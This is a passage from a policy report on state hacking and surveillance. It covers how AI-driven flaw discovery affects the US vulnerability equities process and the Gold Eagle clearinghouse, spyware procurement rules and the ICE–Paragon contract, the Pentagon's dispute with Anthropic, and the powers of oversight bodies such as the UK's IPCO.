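In 2017 RAND, an American research organisation, estimated *p* at about 5.7% from a private collection of zero-days. The table compares this estimate with two higher rates to illustrate faster discovery.

| Yearly chance that others find the flaw | Still exclusive after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 84% | 75% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 60% | 40% | 6% | 1% |

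At the RAND rate, keeping a single flaw looks fairly safe, because the chance that no one else has found it would take nearly 12 years to fall to one half. At a rate of 60% a year, it would take about nine months.

A stockpile is riskier than a single flaw. If an agency holds ten flaws, the RAND rate implies only a 56% chance that nobody else will find any of them within a year, assuming the discoveries are independent. The RAND rate is probably too low for this purpose, because it counts only discoveries that became public. A foreign intelligence service that found the same flaw and used it quietly would not appear in the data.

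The formula also treats all discoveries alike, although the board should care a great deal who makes them. If the software's maker finds the flaw and fixes it, the government loses its access and the public is safer. If a criminal gang finds it first, people may suffer harm that earlier disclosure would have prevented. So a high *p* always reduces the benefit of keeping a flaw, but how much it raises the risk of harm depends on whether attackers or defenders are searching.

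### Why AI makes rediscovery more likely

AI increases both the number of people who can search for flaws and the chance that each of them succeeds. If ten teams examine a program and each has a 1% chance per year of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it within a year is about 10%. With a hundred equally skilled teams, the chance is 63%.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. Much of the change on the defenders' side comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, the model found thousands of serious flaws, some in code that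 was decades old. Old flaws matter to the decision to disclose because a government might have felt safe keeping one that everybody had missed for twenty years.

A ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt reported that in April 2026, Mythos found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws publicly disclosed across all software in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

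In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that hostile groups were also moving towards industrial-scale use of AI. With the report, Google announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the flaw first.

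None of these figures measures *p* directly. If discoveries double and the number of undiscovered flaws stays the same, a rough guess is that *p* also doubles. The RAND rate would rise to 11.4%, and the chance of five years' exclusivity would fall from 75% to about 55%. That is a large drop, but 55% is still far above the 1% in the last row of the table. The true effect could be greater for widely used software, which attracts the most searching, or smaller if programmers are adding new flaws as fast as AI finds old ones.

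The raw counts are also hard to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 entries in the public catalogue of flaws. Some findings may be duplicates or mistakes, and others may be waiting for a fix. The same article describes research by the security firm VulnCheck, which found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, roughly the same share as for flaws in general. This is reassuring about the average flaw, but less so about the flaws a government would keep, because it chooses those for their usefulness in breaking into systems.

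Google also counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, down from a record of 100, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026). So attacks were not rising steadily before Mythos arrived, and the 2025 count is a useful baseline for later years.

How an agency found a flaw now matters too. If it used a commercial AI model, anyone else with a similar model may well find the same flaw, so the agency should assume a high *p*. A flaw that several strong models have missed may stay secret for years. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how faster discovery could reduce the number of exploits available to governments. This could make disclosure easier, because most flaws would no longer be worth keeping, but it could also make agencies more determined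 to keep the few that still are.

### Changing the review

In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the coming surge in AI-discovered flaws requires changes to how the United States decides which ones to keep. Their view carries weight because neither is a long-standing opponent of the VEP. Daniel was responsible for cybersecurity policy in the White House when the process began to work properly, and Healey called it "a good process for a critical function" in an earlier article.

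Reviewing kept flaws only once a year is a weak point. At the RAND rate of 5.7% a year, others would find about one in eighteen of them before the next review. At 60%, they would find more than half. To keep the risk between reviews at 5.7%, the board would have to review each flaw about every three weeks at the 60% rate, or about every three months at a 20% rate.

Volume is another problem. The charter expects specialists to discuss disputed flaws one at a time and the board to meet monthly. If the number of flaws agencies submitted in a year were just 1% of Project Glasswing's 23,000 findings, the board would have to deal with about 19 at each meeting. It could manage this if most cases were uncontroversial, but to handle thousands it would have to decide by category or let software do much of the review.

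Under one possible rule, an agency would automatically disclose any flaw it finds using a widely available AI model, unless it applies for an exception. This would reserve the board's time for difficult cases and account for the high chance that others can find the same flaw. An agency might give up a useful tool before knowing what it was worth, but this matters less than it used to, since an agency that can find flaws cheaply can also replace the ones it discloses.

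### Gold Eagle

The Trump administration has meanwhile created a separate body for flaws found with AI. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, check the results and help distribute fixes. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) calls it the first significant operational step under the order's clearinghouse directive. (Section 3 of the order deals with access to the AI models themselves.)

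Reports enter through VINCE, an existing system belonging to the CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded group at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), VINCE will use automation and AI to analyse the reports and rank them by priority. The centre's staff can then coordinate disclosure with the software's maker. Participation is voluntary. The government has not revealed which companies are taking part, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*.

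It is unclear how Gold Eagle relates to the VEP. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the officials who make up the clearinghouse. They include the Treasury secretary, the heads of the main civilian cybersecurity bodies, and two officials whose organisations hack, the defense secretary and the director of the NSA. The VEP charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, which, on a plain reading, would include a flaw that a company reports to Gold Eagle.

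If a bank used an AI model to find a serious flaw in a common database and reported it, the NSA might be able to recommend that the government keep the flaw, or might use it while the maker prepared a fix. Nothing suggests that this has happened, and there may be unpublished rules against it. But no public document appears to rule it out, and companies that suspect it could happen have a good reason not to report flaws. A published rule that the government will never keep a flaw reported for repair, or use it before it is fixed, would remove most of the doubt.

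Critics have focused on more practical problems. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris argues that the clearinghouse can coordinate only its own participants, and that researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like. She also warns that a central store of unfixed flaws is an attractive target because a thief could take them all at once. The Shadow Brokers' leak shows that this risk is real.

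Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing the job well. He would rather rebuild the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress had given this role before the administration cut the agency back. Other critics doubt that the Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, has the necessary expertise or researchers' trust. CISA has responded that it is helping to run the clearinghouse.

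The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) opposes any central role for the state. It prefers the existing practice, in which those who find flaws report them directly to the software's makers under shared norms, and cites Project Glasswing as a success. This approach avoids giving the NSA a list of unfixed flaws, but it does not settle who will help the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. These volunteers may receive hundreds of reports from companies with far more staff.

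A narrower Gold Eagle has some support. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, thinks the government has an important role in telling people about flaws and what to do about them. Moussouris agrees that checking reports, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if the clearinghouse did it well. But Moussouris thinks the CERT Coordination Center has too few analysts for a programme of this size, and that reports could wait for weeks or months.

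The shortage of people to fix flaws may matter more than any clearinghouse. Moussouris's article reports that software makers had patched 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid bugs on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, or about 6%, but it also gives a lower figure, stating that the dashboard had been stuck at 27 fixes since May.

### When disclosure causes harm

A flaw becomes more dangerous for a while after disclosure, because attackers can learn about it from the announcement or by comparing the old code with the fix. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) reports that the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first confirmed attack has fallen from about ten months to three hours in five years. Organisations take 243 days on average to install a fix, so attackers may have about eight months to use a publicly known flaw.

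Even a careful disclosure can go wrong if word of the flaw leaks before a fix is ready. Suppose researchers use an AI model to find a serious flaw in a programming language that many websites depend on, and report it privately to the language's developers. If the report leaks, attackers will know where to look. Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers can now use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes, and in March 2026 the security firm Mandiant said that fixes lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days. Website owners would have to choose between staying online with a known flaw and limiting access until the fix arrived.

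The researchers in this example do what advocates of disclosure recommend, and many sites could still have serious problems that week. The researchers should still disclose the flaw, because other people with similar models could find it too, perhaps without telling anyone. The risk of a leak is a better argument for limiting who knows about a flaw before the fix is ready than for keeping quiet. It is also an argument against putting many unfixed flaws in one government database.

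Software fixes can themselves cause damage. Hendrix and Faler describe outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA, which suggested that the rush to install fixes was breaking systems. An equities board could reasonably delay a disclosure by a few weeks so that a maker can test its fix or a hospital can prepare for it. This risk of damage is a much weaker reason to keep a flaw secret for years, because users will usually have to install the fix eventually, and somebody else may find the flaw in the meantime.

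## Bans on buying spyware

When spyware escapes the equities review, the government can still set limits at the point of purchase. A procurement ban can cover buying, use or both. If it covers only buying, an agency may still be able to use a free trial. A ban on use applies however the agency got the tool.

Export controls and sanctions restrict the dealings of people and companies outside the government. An export control limits what companies may send abroad or to a named customer. In 2021, for example, the US Commerce Department put NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, on its Entity List. The listing makes it difficult for American companies to do business with NSO Group but does not itself stop an American agency from buying Pegasus. A sanction cuts a named person or company off from most dealings with Americans. In 2024, the Treasury sanctioned people linked to Intellexa, which makes the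 spyware Predator. It lifted the sanctions on three of them in December 2025, Michigan Public reports, and one of the three was convicted in Greece two months later over Predator abuses.

A procurement ban is useful mainly because spyware companies want American customers. NSO has spent close to $8 million lobbying the US government since 2020, and said in a legal filing that it was "reasonably foreseeable" that an American agency would use Pegasus. A company that hopes to sell to American agencies has a reason to turn down buyers whose conduct would disqualify it.

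### What Executive Order 14093 forbids

President Biden signed Executive Order 14093 in March 2023. The order prohibits "operational use" of spyware, which means using it to get into somebody's computer remotely and without consent. News reports often describe the order as a ban on buying spyware, but its section on procurement only requires an agency to review the available intelligence and consider the risks before it buys.

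The order's definition of commercial spyware covers products from suppliers of any nationality, even when sold through a reseller or subsidiary. It does not cover tools that government programmers write for their own agency. It most likely also excludes a single exploit bought from a broker, because that is not a complete suite.

An agency may not use a product if it finds, based on credible information, that the product poses either of two significant risks. The first is a risk to the security of the US government. Evidence of this risk includes a foreign government having used the product to break into American officials' devices, or a supplier that keeps customers' data without permission or is controlled by a foreign government or person that spies on the United States.

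The other risk is improper use by foreigners. This risk may exist if a foreign government has used the product, or another product from the same supplier, to spy on journalists, activists or politicians in order to intimidate them or suppress dissent. The same applies to tracking Americans without proper legal authority, and to selling to governments credibly linked to systematic repression in the State Department's human rights reports. The agency must also consider whether the supplier knew of the problem and did anything about it, such as cancelling a contract.

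Suppose a company sold spyware to a government that used it on opposition journalists, and then cut that customer off. The order's text would allow an American agency either to find that the risk remains significant and refuse to use the product, or to find that cutting off the customer had solved the problem.

Once the agency has made this judgement, one of six senior officials must certify that the risks are not significant: the defense secretary, the attorney general, the homeland security secretary, the director of national intelligence, or the head of the CIA or NSA. Only the attorney general can delegate the certification, and only to the deputy attorney general. The head of the agency must also notify the president's national security adviser and wait seven days, unless the adviser clears the use sooner.

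The order exempts testing, research, cybersecurity work and criminal investigations into the sale or use of spyware. The same six officials can waive a prohibition for up to a year in "extraordinary circumstances" if there is no feasible alternative. They must tell the president within 72 hours.

Agencies that buy spyware for operations report every year to the national security adviser on what they have bought, what they use and what they have stopped using. The order does not require them to tell the public or Congress. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a person whose phone an agency hacked with forbidden spyware could not sue for a breach of the order. They might still have a claim under the Constitution or another law.

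These restrictions fall far short of a blanket ban. The Biden administration wrote the risk tests around foreign misuse, so they have little to do with how an American agency plans to use the spyware. If ICE wanted to use a product on protesters in Chicago, for example, the Constitution and surveillance law might forbid it, but the order's two tests would not cover that use.

A president can also revoke the order without Congress. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order 14094* records that President Trump revoked Biden's next numbered order, on regulatory review, on 20 January 2025. The spyware order appears to be still in force. ICE (2026) told Congress in an April letter that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) "complies with all requirements" in it, and there has been no public sign of a revocation since. But even while the order is in force, people outside the government may be unable to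 tell whether agencies obey it.

### ICE and Paragon

The best-documented test of Executive Order 14093 is a $2 million contract between ICE and the American subsidiary of Paragon Solutions, an Israeli-founded company. Paragon makes Graphite, spyware that can break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything. ICE signed the contract in September 2024. In October, about a week after news of the contract broke, the Biden administration issued a stop-work order while it checked whether the deal complied with the executive order.

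Late that year, the American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon and merged it with REDLattice, an American cybersecurity company. In early 2025, WhatsApp revealed that someone had used Graphite to target about 90 of its users in various countries. Researchers at The Citizen Lab in Toronto confirmed that the targets included journalists and activists in Italy.

ICE reactivated the contract at the end of August 2025 (the Immigration Policy Tracking Project dates the procurement record to 30 August). On 6 October, three Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to DHS to ask about the legal basis for using the spyware and who its targets would be (Lee, Brown and Ansari, 2025). ICE closed out the contract on 20 January 2026, before anyone had answered their letter.

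Todd Lyons, ICE's acting director, replied on 1 April and gave fentanyl trafficking as a particular reason for approving the spyware. In May, DHS said that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or the company that had acquired it, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). The department would not say whether ICE could still use Paragon's tools through a third party.

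Sources disagree about whether ICE ever used Graphite. NPR's *ICE acknowledges it is using powerful spyware* (2026) treated the letter as the first indication that ICE was using it. Access Now, a digital-rights group, says ICE told members of Congress it had used Paragon's tools in drug trafficking cases. But the letter does not name Paragon or Graphite or describe any operation. It says "any use" of the technology "will comply" with the Constitution, which would be true even if agents had not yet used it. By 19 May, the report carried by Michigan Public called it an open question whether ICE had ever used the tool it bought from Paragon.

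The more cautious reading is probably right. The letter shows that ICE approved some commercial spyware for operations, but not which product or whether agents have hacked anyone with it. ICE had also closed the Paragon contract ten weeks earlier, so if Lyons meant Graphite, either ICE had another way to get it or the approval was no longer much use. In a July letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), Senator Gary Peters was still asking ICE whether it had deployed Graphite and against how many people.

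It is also unclear from the letter whether the right official approved the spyware. Lyons wrote "I certified" that the tool posed no significant risk, but the order gives that job to the homeland security secretary and does not allow the secretary to delegate it. The secretary may have signed a separate certification that the letter did not mention. If not, ICE did not follow the order's procedure, and Congress learned of this only because Lyons happened to describe it.

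Other documents suggest a wider purpose than combating fentanyl. The news site 404 Media sued for the contract records, and by June 2026 ICE had released 77 of 673 potentially relevant pages, most of them heavily redacted. In an unredacted passage quoted in 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract*, Paragon's overview of its software describes supporting a mission of "enforcing the nation's immigration and customs laws". This is sales language and does not prove how ICE meant to use the product, but immigration enforcement would reach far more people than a campaign against drug cartels.

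The order delayed the purchase by about ten months, whereas a government without such a rule might have started using the spyware straight away. But nobody has published the result of the compliance review, and Access Now points out that the reactivation does not prove that officials ever finished it. The order's success in this case therefore depended largely on the White House's willingness to enforce it.

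### Whether the sale changed anything

One explanation for the reactivation is that Paragon had become American-owned. Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, described the order as a ban on spyware controlled by a foreign government or person. Quintin argued that the sale let ICE circumvent the order, and called this an "end run" that ignored the spirit of the rule.

The order's wording does not support the idea that a sale is enough. Foreign control is only one of several grounds for finding a security risk, and it is narrower than Quintin describes, because the foreign owner must be engaged in intelligence activities directed against the United States. An ordinary Israeli or French company would not meet that test simply by being foreign, so becoming American would not change its status on this ground.

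The other grounds mostly concern the product's history. If the Italian authorities used Graphite to intimidate journalists or suppress dissent, AE Industrial Partners' later purchase of the company did not change that. The order also covers changes of name or owner, since it applies to anyone who owns, resells, repackages or rebrands a spyware suite.

ICE has a better argument under the clause about what the supplier has done to remove the risk. Paragon told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* that it had ended its contract with Italian intelligence agencies after Italy declined its help in checking whether somebody had used the tool on a journalist. An agency could reasonably count this in Paragon's favour. Critics could reply that cutting off one customer after a scandal doesn't show that the company can prevent another scandal. Both positions fit the text, and only the agency's analysis would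 show whether ICE relied on this clause, on the sale or on something else.

A change of owner could still weaken the order less directly. It would remove the foreign-control problem for a supplier that had one. It also makes purchases harder to trace. Services from a closed contract may continue under a third company's contract that bundles several products, and a search of procurement records for "Paragon" would not find them. DHS's statement in May covered Paragon and its acquirer but not a third company of this kind.

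NSO may provide a clearer test. It announced in late 2025 that American investors had acquired it, and then appointed David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, as its chairman. The current status of the acquisition is unclear. When the Commerce Department listed NSO in 2021, it found that foreign governments had used the company's spyware to target journalists, activists and embassy workers, which closely resembles the order's description of improper use. An agency's decision to certify Pegasus mainly because NSO had American owners would be hard to reconcile with the order's text.

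### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the Paragon case, a rule restricted the government's own purchases, but in 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power against Anthropic, an AI company that wanted to limit the government's use of its model, Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

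In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop those two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with spying or sabotage. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

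On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

Anthropic defended its limits partly on technical grounds, as it did not think Claude was reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human involvement. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. For example, an official might lawfully look up one person's public posts and travel, but a model could do the same for millions of people at once.

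The Pentagon answered that the government, not a supplier, decides how the armed forces use lawful tools. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by WFMD, said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal, or for autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the two limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. A defender of the Pentagon could still object to the principle of a supplier setting limits, because a commander cannot be sure in advance how the supplier will interpret them during an operation.

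Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

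### Two courts, two answers

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process before acting. The court also found that Hegseth had acted arbitrarily and had violated section 3252 of Title 10, the statute the Pentagon relied on.

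The evidence in that ruling damages the Pentagon's case. The government's whole written rationale was a four-page memo, produced after two of the three actions the memo was supposed to justify. The government's original assessment relied on Anthropic having backdoor access to Claude once the military had installed it, but the government later retreated from this claim, and the court found it undisputed that no such access existed. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and its limits on that use were only contract terms, which it could not enforce through the software.

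The court also thought the Pentagon's behaviour was inconsistent with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before declaring it a threat. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the designation, and the government was still discussing work with it on Mythos, the model that finds software flaws. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but found the much broader penalties illegal.

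The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority found "ample support" for the designation and held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job.

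These rulings can both stand because they concern separate designations and the D.C. Circuit has no authority over the California court. They are still hard to reconcile, since both courts considered the same dispute over the same two limits. Much of the difference probably comes from how far each court deferred to the defense secretary.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that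 the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 Act stands despite Anthropic's victory in California.

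### Who holds the buying power

The Paragon and Anthropic cases are linked by a 2018 Act as well as by timing. The Act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which coordinates supply-chain decisions across the government, and it contains the power that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. Executive Order 14093 asks the council to consider whether commercial spyware poses a supply-chain risk. The same law could therefore help to exclude from government supply chains a spyware company whose product foreign governments had used against American officials, or an AI company that refused to let its product be used for mass surveillance.

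Government buying power doesn't necessarily promote restraint. In October 2024, the government used it to stop ICE from using a powerful surveillance tool, at least for a time. In February 2026, the government used it to heavily penalize a supplier for trying to limit surveillance. The result depended on what the people in charge of the purchase wanted, and in both cases a change of administration had put different people in charge.

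This could weaken suppliers' own limits on access to AI models. A company with many private customers may survive losing its government contracts. It is in much more danger if the government can also forbid its own contractors to deal with the company, because those contractors may be some of the company's largest customers. Other AI companies that have seen what happened to Anthropic may decide not to ask for similar limits. This effect will be difficult to measure, because there will be no court case if a company never refuses.

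The law also gave Anthropic, which had lost business, a better chance to challenge the government than it gave people whose phones an agency might hack. Anthropic could take its exclusion to court, and the California case forced the government to produce its reasons. Under Executive Order 14093, no one can sue over a decision to buy or use spyware, and the analysis behind ICE's certification remains secret.

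Congress could reduce this imbalance by putting the spyware order into law, as Access Now recommends, and requiring agencies to report their certifications to Congress. A statute would survive a change of president, but agencies would still judge their own purchases unless the statute gave that decision to someone else. A useful rule for AI suppliers would let the government stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, but require evidence of a real security threat before it orders anyone else to stop buying from that company.

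## Oversight bodies and what they can see

Warrants, equities reviews and spyware rules all depend on someone finding out whether agencies obey them, which is mainly the job of oversight bodies. These bodies need at least three separate powers, and a body can hold one without the others, which makes them hard to rank from weak to strong.

An oversight body can see what an agency does if it has access to the agency's records, logs, staff and computer systems. To understand what it sees, it needs people with enough technical skill. It has the power to compel if it can make the agency stop an operation, delete data or accept publication of what it did.

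If police spyware keeps copying messages from a suspect's phone for a week after the warrant expires, an inspector who sees only the warrant file will find a cancellation form with the right date. An inspector with access to the server logs could discover the extra week, but only by knowing which log to open and how to read it. Even then, the inspector may have no legal power to order the police to delete the messages, and may have to ask them instead.

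| Body | See | Understand | Compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCO (UK) | Records, staff and systems | Inspectors, with part-time expert advice | Can refuse warrants; mostly recommends after that |
| Technology Advisory Panel (UK) | Through IPCO | Yes | No |
| CNCTR (France) | Yes, but the services hold the hacked data | Partly | Can take disputes to a court |
| TIB (Netherlands) | The application | Yes, for a small body | Can block a hack in advance |
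| CTIVD (Netherlands) | Direct access to systems | Yes | Can stop some hacks and order deletion |
| Intelligence committees (US) | What agencies report, plus subpoenas | Limited | Through budgets and legislation |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | Counter-terrorism records | Depends on its members | No |

### Britain's inspectors and their advisers

IPCO, whose judicial commissioners approve hacking warrants, also inspects the agencies that use them. It made 393 inspections in 2024, including 157 of law enforcement agencies and 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Having both jobs in one office is useful because inspectors can tell the commissioners what happened after they approved a warrant. IPCO is building a system that will let commissioners flag a warrant for later inspection. The drawback is that an inspector who thinks a commissioner should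 have refused a warrant works for the same office as that commissioner.

IPCO has strong powers of access, although a minister recently challenged them. During an inspection of the Foreign Office in November 2023, inspectors learned of documents that officials had cited in applications for action abroad by the intelligence services. The Foreign Office refused to show them, the first time a public authority had refused IPCO a document. On 3 July 2024, the foreign secretary upheld the refusal, arguing that the documents were outside IPCO's remit and that a summary was enough.

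The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Brian Leveson, sent the next foreign secretary a legal analysis and a formal demand under IPCO's power to require disclosure. IPCO received the documents that September. Getting them took ten months, and IPCO knew to ask for them only because the applications mentioned them by name.

The Technology Advisory Panel advises IPCO on technical questions. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes six members, three of them academics and three with backgrounds in the defence industry or the intelligence services. Each has a contract for 20 days a year, for a total of 120 days, or a little over half of one full-time job, though the panel's chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, works more than the contract requires. MI5, SIS and GCHQ had a combined budget of £4.5 billion in 2024–25. IPCO oversees these agencies and some 600 other public bodies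 on a 2025–26 budget of £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before.

The panel advises judges, joins inspections and looks out for new technology. Its members have attended inspections of GCHQ's equities process. This gives Britain an outside check that the American process lacks. But the panel offers no opinion on how many flaws GCHQ should keep, and Calder told Computer Weekly that its members are advisers who "don't set policy".

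IPCO also does not have to ask for the panel's advice. Computer Weekly understands that Leveson approved the order requiring Apple to provide access to encrypted data without consulting the panel. He may have had enough technical advice from elsewhere, but Parliament created the panel to advise on questions like the effect of weakening encryption.

IPCO's ability to compel agencies is uneven, but it can be forceful when an agency needs its permission. In late 2021 inspectors found several errors in how UK NACE, a government body that protects sites from eavesdropping, obtained communications data. IPCO's *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers* says the commissioner took the "extraordinary step" of telling UK NACE to stop approving its own requests. According to The Record, Leveson had concluded that UK NACE was not then competent to use the power lawfully without close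 supervision.

IPCO has had much less success with the Home Office, which runs an ageing computer system that police use to manage intercepted material. IPCO's *Annual Report 2022* explains that agencies had discovered they could not delete some data from the system when an operation ended. The Home Office had planned a replacement for 2020, postponed it to 2025–26, and in July 2024 abandoned plans for a central replacement. IPCO understood the problem for years and called the lack of a coherent plan "unacceptable", but it could not make the Home Office build a new system.

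IPCO also lacks full control over publication, because the prime minister decides, in consultation with IPCO, whether to leave anything out of its annual report. Leveson submitted the report on 2024 in July 2025, and Parliament ordered it to be printed in December, when some of the events in it were nearly two years old. However, Leveson could put everything in the public version of that report, without the usual secret letter to the prime minister.

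Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is in a weaker position. In December 2025, it welcomed the first signs of action on the "long-standing inadequacy" of its governance, resources and remit (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025).

### What inspectors found about police hacking

IPCO's most informative work on hacking was a set of inspections in 2022 that compared police forces. Inspectors examined records and interviewed the people who applied for warrants and those who carried out the hacks. Several commissioners and members of the advisory panel joined the inspections, especially for complex cases at agencies such as the National Crime Agency.

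The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) found reasonable compliance with the law overall but "significant inconsistencies" in how police forces handled warrants. Forces differed in how they applied for warrants, described what officers would do, and reviewed, kept and deleted the data. They were not meeting a mandatory training requirement, and staff often did not understand how the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 differed from the police law they were used to. Some put all the information they had into an application, hoping it would include what the judge needed.

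There was also no formal accreditation for the people and organisations doing the hacking, and no national agreement on how to operate the tools or check that they worked properly. This affects the fairness of trials as well as privacy, because if a tool alters a file while copying it, a court may convict someone on unreliable evidence.

These findings show the value of inspection. The inspectors found problems that commissioners had not stopped while approving nearly every application. A judge who considers one application at a time cannot easily notice that two forces delete data on different schedules.

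IPCO also raised the lack of ministerial oversight of police hacking abroad. This gap broke no rules, and no single warrant would have revealed it because each could be lawful. Guidance followed, but it is easier to ignore or withdraw than a legal duty, which IPCO had no power to create.

IPCO wanted steps on accreditation during 2023, and its summary of that year reported that the National Police Chiefs' Council had begun "an extensive programme of work" on the problems. This is evidence that criticism led to action, but it does not show that the forces now delete data properly. The best way to find out would be to repeat the 2022 inspections with the same questions.

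Error counts are a poor measure of compliance because they depend on how many mistakes are noticed as well as how many agencies make. IPCO recorded seven errors in targeted hacking by the intelligence agencies in 2024 and two by the police and other bodies, compared with more than 3,000 warrants. Agencies report most errors themselves, so an agency with poor internal checks may appear to have a very good record.

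MI5's recorded errors in using large sets of personal data rose from 43 in 2023 to 113 in 2024, after it introduced stricter audits of the reasons staff gave for searching them. Most were typing mistakes. The rise probably reflects better oversight rather than more mistakes by staff. Inspectors can also find problems that an agency had not noticed. When IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ in 2023 to check their memory sticks, laptops and similar devices, each agency was unable to find a considerable number of them. Most of the missing devices were encrypted or needed a PIN.

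People affected by an error rarely hear about it. IPCO must tell them only if the error caused them significant harm or prejudice and telling them is in the public interest. IPCO investigated 11 potentially serious errors in 2023 and decided that two met the test. One concerned the seizure of migrants' mobile phones and the other a wrongful arrest.

### When an agency misleads its inspectors

The Agent X affair shows that oversight can depend heavily on an agency's honesty. MI5 has a policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are. An MI5 officer broke this policy when talking to a BBC journalist, but MI5 twice assured IPCO that nobody had. The investigation IPCO published called these responses seriously flawed, and Leveson said that IPCO and the courts "were misled". According to Computer Weekly, IPCO had changed a draft report because of MI5's false information.

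Inspection also worked in the same case. In 2022, IPCO's inspectors found significant failings in how MI5 handled this informant and required immediate changes. They appear to have done better when examining MI5's conduct than when relying on its word about a conversation. The investigation found that MI5's file contained evidence that should have prompted further questions.

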